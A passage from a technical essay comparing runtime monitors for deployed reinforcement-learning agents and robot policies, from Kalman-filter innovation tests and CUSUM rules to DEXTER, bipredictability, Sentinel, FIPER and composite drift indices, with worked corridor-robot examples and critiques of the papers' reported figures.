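
If the filter's model is right, this score follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. The reading therefore fails a test at the 5 per cent level. With several sensors, ν becomes a vector and S a matrix, so the score becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν. The degrees of freedom then equal the number of sensors. For two sensors, the 5 per cent threshold is 5.99.

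The threshold comes from the model, so in theory an operator can set it without a library of normal runs. In practice 5 per cent is far too lenient for an alarm, because the robot takes a reading at every step and would raise a false alarm about every second trip. Raising the threshold to 10.8 cuts this to one false alarm per 1,000 steps. If the wheels wear down and the robot advances only 0.6 cells per step, a monitor with the higher threshold raises the alarm after about nine steps on average. (The robot that stalls is harder to monitor than this smoother one, so the figure isn't comparable with the 17 steps for TD errors.)

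Small persistent faults need a different test, which averages the innovations over many steps. A steady bias of 0.15 in the innovations adds only 0.15²/0.09 = 0.25 to the average score. It raises the share of readings above 3.84 from 5 per cent to about 8, too small a change to notice on a single trip. But the innovations of a correct filter are independent, so their average over n steps has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n. After 36 steps that is 0.05, so a bias of 0.15 is three standard deviations.

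Averaging the innovations rather than their squares matters here, because squaring removes the signs that show the errors all point the same way. The sum of 36 squared scores should be about 36, with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the bias adds only 9, barely more than one standard deviation. However, the squared score does catch noise that has grown in both directions, which leaves the average innovation at zero.

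A monitor can also test whether the innovations are independent by measuring the correlation between each one and the one before it. Willsky calls the innovations of a correct filter "white", meaning that they contain no pattern from one step to the next. In *Fault detection by adaptive nonlinear filtering*, Krishnan (1981) writes that after a fault the filter can no longer track the system, large errors develop in the state estimate, and the innovations stop being white.

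### What the filter absorbs

The filter uses every innovation to correct its estimate, whether the innovation comes from the robot's movement or from a fault, and this can hide the fault.

If a knock makes the range sensor read two cells too long, the average innovation at the next step is 2.0, for a score of 44, which is enough to trigger an alarm in any well-designed monitor. But the filter then moves its estimate 44 per cent of the way towards the bad reading. The following innovations average 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and within a few steps they look normal. By then the filter puts the robot two cells farther from the dock than it is, and its predictions agree with the sensor. If the knock happened overnight and the filter took its starting position from the first reading in the morning, the innovations would look normal from the beginning.

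A gradual fault is harder to catch because there is no initial jump. If the sensor's error grows by c cells per step, the average innovation settles where each correction just keeps up with the growth:

Kν = c, so ν = c/K

With c = 0.067, the innovation settles at 0.15, the steady bias from the example above. By the time the average over 36 steps reaches three sigma, the sensor is wrong by 2.4 cells and the estimate by nearly as much. In a long corridor, the robot could be well off course before the alarm goes off.

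Some sensor faults remain visible. If the sensor jams at 3 while the robot is ten cells away, the first innovation is about −6. After that, the filter keeps predicting that the robot will move 0.9 cells closer while the reading stays at 3, so the innovation settles at 0.9/0.44, or about +2.0. This gives a score of 46 at every step until the jam ends.

A second sensor also helps. If two equally accurate range sensors measure the same distance and one reads two cells too long, the filter settles halfway between them. The faulty sensor's innovations average +1 and the other's −1, and no correction to the position estimate can bring both averages to zero. The operator still has to find out which sensor is wrong.

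A monitor can't detect a fault from the innovations if the fault leaves their distribution unchanged. For example, if the only position sensor has a constant offset of two cells, the innovations return to normal once the filter has adjusted, because a robot two cells farther away would produce the same readings. The filter needs some other evidence of position, like the contact switch at the dock.

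### Which part has failed

Innovations can also reveal a fault without identifying it. Wheels that fall 0.067 cells short at every step produce the same average innovation, 0.15, as a sensor whose error grows by 0.067 cells per step, because both make the reading longer than the filter predicted. Hajiyev and Caliskan, in *Sensor/actuator fault diagnosis based on statistical analysis of innovation sequence*, found the same ambiguity in aircraft. With an ordinary Kalman filter, a fault in either the sensors or the actuators (the parts that move the control surfaces) changes the test statistics. They propose a separate procedure to tell the two apart.

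Willsky's multiple-model method runs several filters side by side, each built for a different hypothesis. After every reading, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well. In the corridor, a filter for sound wheels predicts 9.1 for the next reading and one for worn wheels predicts 9.4. The actual reading, 9.7, is 4.5 times as likely if the wheels are worn. If the operator gave worn wheels a probability of 1 per cent beforehand, it's now 4.3 per cent, and a few more readings like this would leave little doubt that the wheels are worn.

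During months of normal operation, the probability of worn wheels may become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, after which no evidence can raise it again. Willsky therefore set a lower limit on the probability, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, and found that the exact value made little difference. He also reset filters whose estimates had drifted too far from the data.

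A strict treatment also has to allow for faults that begin at any time. If one of N models is normal and at most one change occurs during k steps, there are k(N − 1) + 1 possible histories, each needing its own filter. Four kinds of fault and 100 steps would require 401 filters. Willsky's alternative, the generalized likelihood ratio method, uses only the filter for normal operation. It treats a fault as an added disturbance of known shape that begins at an unknown time and may have an unknown size, and checks the innovations for the effect of that disturbance.

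All these methods depend on how well the filter predicts when nothing is wrong. Willsky describes this as a signal-to-noise problem, because the worse the normal predictions are, the more two hypotheses must differ before anyone can distinguish them. The corridor has one state and a known speed, but engineers can rarely write down such a model for the tasks people give to learning agents.

### When the model is learned

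The usual substitute is a neural network that learns the dynamics from recordings of normal operation. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the monitor scores the difference between the prediction and what happened, which is a learned version of the innovation.

Haider and colleagues built the best-known detector of this kind, an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models (PEDM). Each network in the ensemble predicts a probability distribution for the next state instead of a single value, so the monitor can allow for noise present in training. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, treat PEDM as the state of the art. They report that Haider and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with altered gravity or with every velocity multiplied by a constant, and that it beat the other detectors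 in almost all of these tests.

Other detectors use memory. A recurrent network passes a summary of past observations from one step to the next, and this summary serves as a state estimate even though nobody can read a position from it. Danesh and Fern's detector uses such a network to predict several steps ahead from everything seen so far. It tied with the ensemble on a set of tests with noisy observations, but did much worse when the dynamics changed. The monitor in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents* compares its world model's errors with a rolling mean. This mean has the same weakness as a filter that corrects itself, because a slow enough drift shifts the mean too.

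Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests made the problem too easy. Researchers either added fresh random noise at every step or permanently changed something such as gravity. Real faults are often correlated in time. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes a run of similar errors rather than a new random error in every frame. Such errors may barely affect a one-step prediction. Nasvytis and colleagues also object that most detectors judge each step separately and ignore earlier scores.

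Suppose, for example, that the errors of the robot's range sensor keep their variance of 0.05, but each error is now 0.95 times the previous one plus a little new noise. The errors change slowly, so the filter's estimate follows them. The standard deviation of the innovations falls from 0.30 to 0.18, so a test for large innovations raises fewer alarms than it did when the sensor worked properly, even though the typical error in the estimated position grows from 0.15 to 0.23 cells. The fault does show up in the correlation between neighbouring innovations, which rises from zero to about 0.55. A whiteness test would need about 30 steps to detect this correlation at three sigma.

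### DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues built their own detector, DEXTER, to look for patterns over time. It takes the last ten states and treats each dimension of the state, such as a joint angle, as a short time series. A standard software package then calculates many statistics for each series, including its extremes, number of peaks, correlation with earlier values and frequency content.

An isolation forest turns these statistics into an anomaly score. The forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which splits the training data at random values until the points are separated. An unusual point takes only a few splits to isolate because it sits apart from the rest, so a short path through the trees means a high score. Training requires no examples of faults. DEXTER trains one forest for each dimension of the state and averages their scores.

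A version called DEXTER+C adds the scores up over time with a CUSUM rule:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

where A_t is the current score and Ā is its average in normal operation. The alarm threshold is supposed to give a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal episodes. As printed, however, the algorithm sets the threshold from a sum without the floor at zero and then applies it to a sum with the floor, which can only be higher. If the scores behave like random noise, the real rate is probably nearer 2 per cent. Subtracting the plain average also means that the sum has no tendency to fall while all is well, unlike the CUSUM for the worn wheels, so it would wander into false alarms on long runs.

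To test the detectors, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with uncorrelated noise. At a random point in each test episode, they made the noise correlate with the noise either one or two steps earlier, without changing its strength. They added the noise to the agent's observations in some tests and to the true state in others. To make the comparison fair, they gave the dynamics ensemble a CUSUM rule as well.

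The table shows selected results. The separation score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A missed fault counts as a delay of one full episode, or about 200 steps. "Strong" noise is noise that halves the reward.

| Test | Separation, ensemble | Separation, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, ensemble | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C |
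|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, strong sensor noise, correlated with previous step | 0.60 | 0.93 | 199 | 15 |
| Reacher, strong sensor noise, correlated with previous step | 0.87 | 0.97 | 18 | 12 |
| Reacher, strong sensor noise, correlated with two steps before | 0.50 | 0.61 | 201 | 111 |
| CartPole, minor change in body mass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151 | 46 |
| CartPole, severe outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 | 200 |
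| Reacher, severe outside force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 201 | 55 |

DEXTER is clearly better at finding correlated noise, which its designers built it to find. The ensemble is better at detecting large, sudden changes. In all five of the severe CartPole tests, it raised the alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C needed at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both, which seems right because each compensates for the other's weakness.

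The last row shows the risk when researchers compare detectors only by how well their scores separate normal and abnormal steps. The ensemble separates them almost perfectly, but its alarm almost never goes off. The CUSUM threshold was probably too high, perhaps because a few normal episodes had very large scores.

### Monitoring states without predicting them

A monitor can also ask whether the present state looks like the states from training, without predicting anything. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this inside the policy network. The last layer before the choice of action condenses each image into a list of numbers called features. For every action c, they record the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c of the features in states where the policy chose that action. The score of a new state s with features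 f(s) is its distance from the nearest of these groups:

M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

This score has the same form as the normalised innovation squared, and its threshold also comes from a chi-square distribution: 67.5 for 50 features and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. But it measures the distance from a typical state rather than from the predicted next state.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games, with a frozen policy and a test set in which half the states were abnormal, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The plain version was 88 to 99 per cent accurate on tiny image changes that an attacker had calculated to mislead the policy, even at the smallest strength tested. But it did no better than random guessing in eight of twelve tests that replaced the screen with an image from a different game. This is probably because the attack works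 by shifting the policy's features, whereas a policy trained only on Breakout may convert an image of Space Invaders into ordinary Breakout features.

A more robust version calculates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data, so a few odd recordings can't distort them. It recognised Space Invaders images in Breakout 89 per cent of the time, but its accuracy across all the tests ranged from 46 to 99 per cent, and an operator has no obvious way to know in advance which faults it will detect accurately.

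Like the critic's uncertainty, this score is computed for each state separately, so it misses faults in the order or speed of familiar states. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) look at the order instead. They treat each episode as a string with states as its letters and measure how far the string is from a reference. Their method needs neither rewards nor a model of the environment.

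The best-known of their ten measures is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. For the original robot, a perfect trip is 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0. Every stall repeats a number, which adds one insertion, so the distance from a perfect trip equals the number of stalls. It averages 1.1 with sound wheels and 6.7 with worn ones. The distance also equals the length of the trip minus ten, so in the corridor it contains the same information as the return and is available at the same time.

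Another measure, dynamic time warping, is designed to ignore differences in speed. It can match a repeated 9 with the single 9 in the reference without adding to the distance, so the distance stays zero however often the robot stalls. An operator has to know what kind of fault to expect before choosing a measure.

Lee and Shim tested the measures in a maze of 25 squares, in which the agent moves in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. In each of eight tests, they changed the movement probabilities at random, recorded 1,000 episodes, and compared them with normal episodes using a significance test. The three best measures detected all eight changes, and the worst detected five. None of the measures produced a false alarm in ten tests without a change.

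That false alarm record is weak evidence, because a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce none in ten trials 60 per cent of the time. The method also cuts each episode into overlapping pieces and treats them as separate data, so the significance tests understate the uncertainty. The average Levenshtein distance doesn't consistently increase with the size of the change. It was 2.65 in the normal maze, fell to 2.19 at the second noise level and rose to 3.05 at the third.

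In another CartPole experiment, Lee and Shim raised gravity in seven small steps. Two of the measures detected every step, while the plain Levenshtein distance detected three. But they trained a new agent at each level of gravity, so the strings may differ because the policies differ. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a frozen agent. A monitor that needs hundreds of episodes would also be too slow for most frozen agents.

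### Where the agent is and how surprised it is

Detectors based on innovations or the errors of learned dynamics models measure surprise, meaning how far the latest reading is from the prediction. Those based on feature distances or edit distances track the state estimate itself, meaning where the agent takes itself to be. DEXTER tracks the estimate too, but its statistics also describe how the state changes over ten steps. The table shows how the smooth robot's filter responds to each fault, assuming that the filter receives the same commands as the motors and has the parcels' locations.

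| Condition | Average innovation | Estimated distance to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | starts at 10 and falls by 0.9 per step |
| Parcels 15 cells away | 0 | starts at 15 and falls by 0.9 per step |
| Range readings suddenly two cells too long | 2.0, then 1.1, 0.6, 0.3 and so on towards 0 | becomes two cells too long |
| Range sensor jams at 3 | about −6, later +2.0 | sticks near 1.9 |
| Policy picks "wait" on a fifth of steps | 0 | falls by 0.72 per step |
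| Worn wheels | rises from 0.3 to 0.68 | falls by 0.6 per step and is 0.38 cells too short |
| Charge per step doubled | 0 | normal |

Surprise detects changes in the sensors and in how the world responds. It doesn't flag a longer trip, which is an advantage because a longer trip is not a fault. But it also misses the badly compressed policy. When that policy commands the robot to wait, the filter correctly predicts that the robot will stay where it is, so surprise stays low and only the estimate shows that the robot is wasting time.

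The estimate is harder to interpret because it responds to almost everything. Slow progress may come from the wheels or from the policy, and an estimate that starts at 15 may only reflect a busy day in the parcel room. The monitor therefore has to compare similar trips, as it does with raw values. A sensor fault may also make the estimate wrong in a way that looks normal, and a policy that relies on the same estimate will act on the same error.

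State estimates cover things that the reward rule leaves out. When the robot began to drive on the side of the corridor where people walk, none of the value signals changed. A filter that tracks the robot's sideways position would show the move. If a bent axle is pulling the robot across, the innovations show this within a few steps. If the policy is steering it there, the filter predicts the movement from the commands and the innovations stay at zero, so the operator has to compare the estimated path with paths recorded when the robot kept to its own side.

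## Which signal warns sooner, and whether it warns of harm

The figures of 42 windows for the interaction stream and 184 for the rewards come from an experiment on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot that Greenberg and Mannor also used. *The Informational Cost of Agency* describes the experiment in detail, and Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) give the theory behind it in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. Their monitor raises an alarm when there is a change in how well the agent's observations and actions predict what happens next. It does not look for strange states or poor results.

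### Bipredictability

Hafez and colleagues call their measure bipredictability, P:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely cells has 3.32. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′.

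In this example, the original delivery robot has a perfect range sensor. It always drives forward, so H(A) is zero. It spends the same time in each of the ten cells on average, so H(S) is 3.32 bits. H(S′) is 3.37 bits. Because the robot may stall, 0.47 bits of that uncertainty remain even when the current cell is known. The mutual information is 2.90 bits, and P = 2.90/(3.32 + 3.37) = 0.43. P falls to 0.36 if worn wheels make the next cell harder to predict, and rises to 0.5 with new wheels that never slip.

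No higher value is possible, since the mutual information cannot exceed either H(S) + H(A) or H(S′). Agents that react to what they observe should score lower, because their actions add H(A) to the denominator but add little to the prediction when they follow from the observation. The trained HalfCheetah agents averaged 0.33.

That figure may partly reflect how the experimenters estimated it. They sorted 40 sensor and motor readings per step into three bins each and calculated entropies from windows of 300 steps. Just six readings allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, more than the number of steps in a window, so many combinations may occur at most once. If every observation, action and outcome in a window were different, all the entropies and the mutual information would equal log₂ 300, and P would be exactly one third whatever the agent did. A monitor can still compare one window with another, but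 it may partly be measuring how often the robot repeats itself.

The monitor also tracks the forward uncertainty Hf = H(S′ | S, A), which is what remains unknown about the outcome, and the backward uncertainty Hb = H(S, A | S′), which is what remains unknown about the cause. It also tracks their difference, ΔH = Hf − Hb. A fault in the world is supposed to raise Hf and a fault in the agent is supposed to raise Hb, which would show the operator where to look. This doesn't work in the corridor because worn wheels roughly double both, Hf from 0.47 to 0.97 bits and Hb from 0.42 to 0.87. The two papers report an average ΔH of −0.56, which by definition means more backward than forward uncertainty. Hafez and colleagues read it that way, but *The Informational Cost of Agency* gives the opposite reading.

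### What the 168 trials compare

The experimenters trained 21 agents with two standard algorithms, 11 with SAC and 10 with PPO, and froze them. Each agent then ran for 50 episodes, about 50,000 steps, under each of eight conditions. From the 15th episode on, the experimenters added noise to the actions (1, 3 or 4 per cent) or to the observations (1 or 3 per cent), pushed the torso with a force of 5 or 10 newtons, or raised gravity by a tenth. The eight conditions therefore cover only four kinds of disturbance, at different strengths.

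Each signal's mean and standard deviation came from the normal episodes at the start. The monitor moved its window forward 50 steps at a time, and a disturbance counted as detected once a signal was more than three standard deviations from its mean.

| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay in windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four information measures | 89.3% | 42 |
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 |
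| Hf alone | 70.8% | 69 |
| Hb alone | 69.6% | 75 |
| ΔH alone | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A delay of 42 windows is 2,100 steps, or about two episodes, and 184 windows is about nine episodes. So even the faster monitor would typically miss a critical failure that unfolds within one episode. The reward monitor never raised an alarm in more than half of the trials, so the median for rewards must leave those trials out.

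The headline comparison sets four signals against one, and the experimenters did not match the false alarm rates. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. After the disturbance begins, a run has about 36,000 steps left, enough for 120 windows that don't overlap. A normally distributed signal strays beyond three standard deviations in 0.27 per cent of windows. Without any disturbance, it would do so at least once in

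1 − 0.9973¹²⁰ = 28 per cent

of runs. Four independent signals would do so in 1 − 0.9973⁴⁸⁰ = 73 per cent. The four information measures depend on one another, so their joint rate should lie somewhere in between, and the extra overlapping windows push it up. Real data will not follow these assumptions closely, but some of the 89.3 per cent, and some of the 44.0, are probably alarms that would have sounded anyway. *The Informational Cost of Agency* concedes that it has no false alarm test on fresh, undisturbed data.

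Pooling doesn't explain the whole gap. Compared with the reward alone, P alone still detected 73 per cent of the disturbances, with less than half the delay. But the advantage of single signals seems to come from the SAC agents, where the information measures reacted about one and a half times as strongly as the reward. For the PPO agents, the reward was about as sensitive as each of the other signals, and the monitor did better only because it pooled four of them. Hafez and colleagues also say they left agents with unstable baselines out of the detection rates, but it is unclear how many, since both papers report 168 trials, which is all 21 agents times eight conditions.

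The trials also count disturbances whether or not they cause harm. If a policy can cope with 1 per cent noise on its motors, a reward monitor that raises no alarm is correct, but the table records a miss. *The Informational Cost of Agency* explains some of the misses this way, as noise for which the policy partly compensated. In the corridor, the same monitor would raise an alarm over the new wheels, because it reacts to a rise in P as well as to a fall.

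The experiment also used a simple reward monitor. It judged each window by itself, like a Shewhart chart, although a CUSUM or Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test would detect small lasting losses sooner. The experiment used a single simulated robot and didn't compare bipredictability with TD errors or a learned dynamics model. The result is decent evidence that monitoring the interaction stream reveals some small disturbances earlier than a simple check on rewards. It doesn't establish that monitoring rewards is 4.4 times slower at the same false alarm rate, and it provides no evidence about value estimates.

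### Agents that keep learning

Research on learning agents offers a second comparison. Such an agent has to notice that the world has changed so that it can discard what it has learned and start again. One well-known method, MASTER, published by Wei and Luo in 2021, detects the change through the learner's own performance guarantees. The learner keeps an optimistic estimate, g̃, of the reward it could be earning. While the world stays the same, theory limits how far the actual rewards R can fall short of it. MASTER restarts the learner when the shortfall exceeds that limit:

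average of (g̃ − R) over the last t steps ≥ 3ρ̂(t)

(A second test looks for rewards that are better than the estimate allows.) This is similar to subtracting a critic's forecast from the return, so MASTER is a kind of value monitor.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that the alarm can't sound in practice. The limit is

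ρ̂(t) = 6 (log₂ T + 1) log(T/δ) ρ(t), with ρ(t) ≥ 1/√t

where T is the planned length of the run and δ, below 1, is the permitted probability of error. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average shortfall can never exceed 1. For a run of a million steps, 3ρ̂ is at least 5.2 even at the very end. The world could change from paying the maximum to paying nothing, and MASTER would not react.

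Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum run length for the tests to work at 1.24 billion steps. That figure comes from the test for unexpectedly good rewards, whose threshold is three times that of the test for a shortfall. By the same formula, the shortfall test could work in runs of about 80 million steps or more, but only under the most favourable assumptions. For the simplest learning problem, a repeated choice between two options, they put the minimum at 143 billion steps. In their simulations of such choices, methods that used ordinary change detection did better than MASTER.

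The fault lies in MASTER's threshold, not its signal. The threshold is extremely loose because it has to hold for any learner and any environment that meet MASTER's assumptions. DeepADMR, the radio-network monitor, also compares predictions with experience, but it sets its threshold from recorded errors and doesn't need such a guarantee.

The same group later built *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), which monitors rewards and state transitions directly instead of the learner's performance. At intervals, DARLING takes over for a whole episode and chooses actions at random. For every combination of state, action and time step, it keeps one record of the rewards and one for each possible next state, with a 1 if that state followed and a 0 if not. A change detector checks each record for a shift in its average. If it finds one in any record, the learner starts from scratch.

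DARLING collected more reward than its competitors, including MASTER, in all the tests with sudden changes, across ten simulated tasks of 50,000 episodes each. But total reward is only an indirect measure of detection speed. In the hardest tests, the world changed every 76 episodes on average. By the paper's formula, a task with 11 states, 2 actions and 20 steps would start with about one random episode in every 2,500. At that rate, DARLING can't have detected most of the changes, and much of its lead may come from the learning algorithm inside it. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate the assumptions of their theory, one of which is that there is enough time between changes to detect each one.

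The method also doesn't transfer to frozen agents in real use, because a whole episode of random actions would rarely be safe. In addition, it is designed to detect changes that don't affect the current policy. An alarm that an unused route has become faster is useful to an agent that is still learning, but not to the operator of a frozen agent, which will never take that route.

### Whether only rewards measure harm

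The case for rewards is stronger on relevance than on speed. It has three premises:

1. An operator needs to know about harm, not about change as such.
2. The reward measures harm.
3. If rewards stay normal, a change in states or values has done no harm.

It follows that an alarm from another signal matters only when the rewards fall too, so the operator may as well watch the rewards.

The first premise is reasonable for a frozen agent. The second depends on the reward rule, which may not account for people walking in the corridor. A defender of the argument can answer that the operator should then fix the rule, which is good advice where someone can measure what the rule omits.

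The third premise is the weak one, because it is true only of past harm and an operator acts to prevent future harm. Suppose a bent axle carries the delivery robot a little closer on every trip to an open staircase beside the corridor. For nineteen trips the robot arrives on time and every reward is normal. On the twentieth it falls down the stairs. The rewards measure this harm accurately, but only after it has happened. A filter that tracks the robot's sideways position could have raised an alarm in the first week.

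Whether to act on such an early sign depends on how often it leads to a loss. If an inspection costs c, an accident costs L, and a share q of alarms would otherwise end in an accident that the inspection prevents, then stopping the robot is worthwhile when

qL > c

If an inspection costs 20 and a fall costs 500, one true alarm in 25 is enough to justify inspecting after every alarm. If a fall costs only twice as much as an inspection, more than half the alarms have to be true. Signals of change are therefore better suited to rare, expensive failures. Rewards are suitable when failures are frequent and cheap, because the operator can tolerate a few bad episodes before responding.

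If a robot never fell down stairs in training, then training gave its critic no basis for valuing the edge of a staircase differently from any other part of the floor. Its value estimates may therefore not drop before a fall, even though value estimates appear to warn of harm and to do so early.

### How often an unusual situation ends in failure

The share q has to be measured by experiment, and the best figures come from robots that handle objects. Their policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, so they have no rewards or critic, but the experimenters recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

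In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), two simulated robots had to close a box. They succeeded 91 per cent of the time with boxes like those in the demonstrations, and 41 per cent of the time with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors compared the camera image with images from successful runs. They rarely raised a false alarm on familiar boxes, but on unfamiliar boxes they raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones. Since 59 per cent of those runs failed, q was 0.59, which would justify stopping if failures were serious enough. But the alarms could not help an operator decide which runs to stop, because they sounded on all of them.

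The same kind of monitor did perform well in another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, because unusual images coincided with failure often enough. An operator would have to find out for each task how closely unusual images are connected to failure.

Agia and colleagues' own monitor, Sentinel, checks for two kinds of failure. One is erratic behaviour. The policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. The total rises quickly if a robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

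The other kind of failure is a lack of progress. A robot may put the object in the wrong place or stop moving while its plans remain consistent with one another. Sentinel therefore sends the video to a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress on the task. Answers took 14 seconds on average, a delay Agia and colleagues accept because a stalled robot is less urgent than one that may knock something over.

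The two checks differ in the same way as the disputed signals. The check on plans is fast and measures behaviour, while the check on progress is slow and measures something close to reward. On unfamiliar boxes, the check on plans caught 99 per cent of failures and wrongly stopped only 7 per cent of successes, so it distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones far better than the image monitors did. But it caught only 44 per cent of failures where the main problem was a lack of progress, because such failures can leave its signal unchanged.

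Agia and colleagues also say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them. But Agia later calls the failures "impending" in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

### Either signal or both

Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its checks does. An "or" rule like this reduces misses and adds false alarms. An "and" rule, which waits for both checks to agree, does the reverse. Suppose two independent monitors each give a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal runs and miss 20 per cent of failures:

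| Rule | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 5% | 20% |
| Either monitor | 9.75% | 4% |
| Both monitors | 0.25% | 36% |

Real monitors are rarely independent. The more often they err on the same runs, the more either rule for combining them performs like a single monitor, and the less combining them helps.

An "or" rule works best when the monitors detect different failures, as Sentinel's do. In tests where failure meant a lack of progress, the combination caught 93 per cent of failures, and the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, the check on plans caught 8 of 10 failures, the check on progress caught 9, and the combination caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The robot test had only 20 runs, too few to put much weight on its figures.

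FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. The first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A network learns to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialized network on observations from successful runs, and it copies poorly when an observation is unlike them. The second score measures how uncertain the policy is by calculating the entropy of many action sequences sampled from it. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because a robot may have two equally good ways to grasp an object, which makes the variance high even when the policy is confident in both.

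FIPER adds up each of its two scores over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues reason that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene and may hesitate briefly in a familiar one, but that hesitation in an unfamiliar scene usually indicates a problem. They compared the rules on five tasks, using three ways of setting the thresholds from successful runs. The last column gives the average alarm time as a share of the longest possible run.

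| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | varies with time, loose | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | varies with time, strict | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | varies with time, loose | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score | varies with time, strict | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score | constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

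The 91 per cent is impressive for a rule that needs two signals to agree, but the rule also raises false alarms on a third of successful runs. The loose threshold has no guarantee against false alarms. The other two thresholds do, but only for runs under familiar conditions, and the tests included unfamiliar ones.

The first and last rows give the fairest comparison, because their rules catch nearly the same share of failures. In those rows, the "and" rule flags 35 per cent of successes and the "or" rule 57 per cent, so requiring the second signal does filter out harmless changes. However, the "or" rule raises its alarm a third sooner. Römer and colleagues recommend the "or" rule where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

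The choice of signals matters as much as the rule. In the corridor, an "and" rule could require both abnormal innovations and TD errors that are lower than normal. It would detect worn wheels and a jammed sensor, which disturb both signals, and would correctly ignore the new wheels, which disturb the innovations but improve the TD errors. It would miss the badly compressed policy and the doubled charge, because the filter predicts the robot's movement correctly in both cases. An "or" rule would detect all four faults but would also raise an alarm for the new wheels.

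### A weighted sum

A monitor can also add its signals together. Ameur and colleagues do this in their composite drift index for mobile networks:

D_t = ⅓ D_KPI + ⅓ D_SA + ⅓ I_t D_U

D_KPI measures how far the network's performance figures, such as throughput and delay, are from their reference values. D_SA compares the distribution of states and actions with the reference distribution. D_U measures the change in the agent's uncertainty. The switch I_t is 1 at regular intervals and whenever D_KPI or D_SA is over its own threshold, and 0 otherwise. This saves computing time but lets uncertainty alone trigger the alarm only at those intervals.

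How such a sum behaves depends on its threshold. If each term runs from 0 to 1, one signal can raise the index by at most a third. A threshold of 0.4 therefore requires at least two signals to react, as in an "and" rule. With a threshold of 0.2, one strong signal is enough. Only D_SA is sure to stay between 0 and 1, however. Ameur and colleagues scale the other two terms by a minimum and a maximum, but their plots show the index well above 1, so at least one of these terms must sometimes go far beyond 1 and can then outweigh two normal signals.

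D_KPI is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the performance figures are from their reference averages, relative to their normal variation. It ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't distinguish harm from improvement. A drop in delay raises the index as much as an equal increase does. The method also updates its reference data whenever it finds no drift, so a slow decline can become part of the reference, as it can with a filter that corrects itself.

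Ameur and colleagues tested the index on an agent that divides radio capacity among three kinds of service, and compared the index with adapted versions of three earlier methods. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of drift that the method detected.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite drift index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
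| Unusual states | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Monitoring of the environment | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Rewards | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

The paper claims that the index is up to 23.4 per cent more accurate than the other methods, but these figures do not reproduce that number. The largest gap, over rewards, is 20.8 percentage points, or 30 per cent in relative terms. The share of test data that contained drift, which can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, is also inconsistent. It is 49 per cent for the index and 38 per cent for rewards, so either the methods were tested on different data or the figures are averages of unlike runs. The ranking may well be right, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

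The reward monitor missed only 13 per cent of the drift, less than the other two single-signal methods, though its weakness was false alarms. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, it missed more than half the disturbances. Rewards do not seem to be inherently insensitive, and where the experimenters set the threshold probably matters at least as much as the signal itself.

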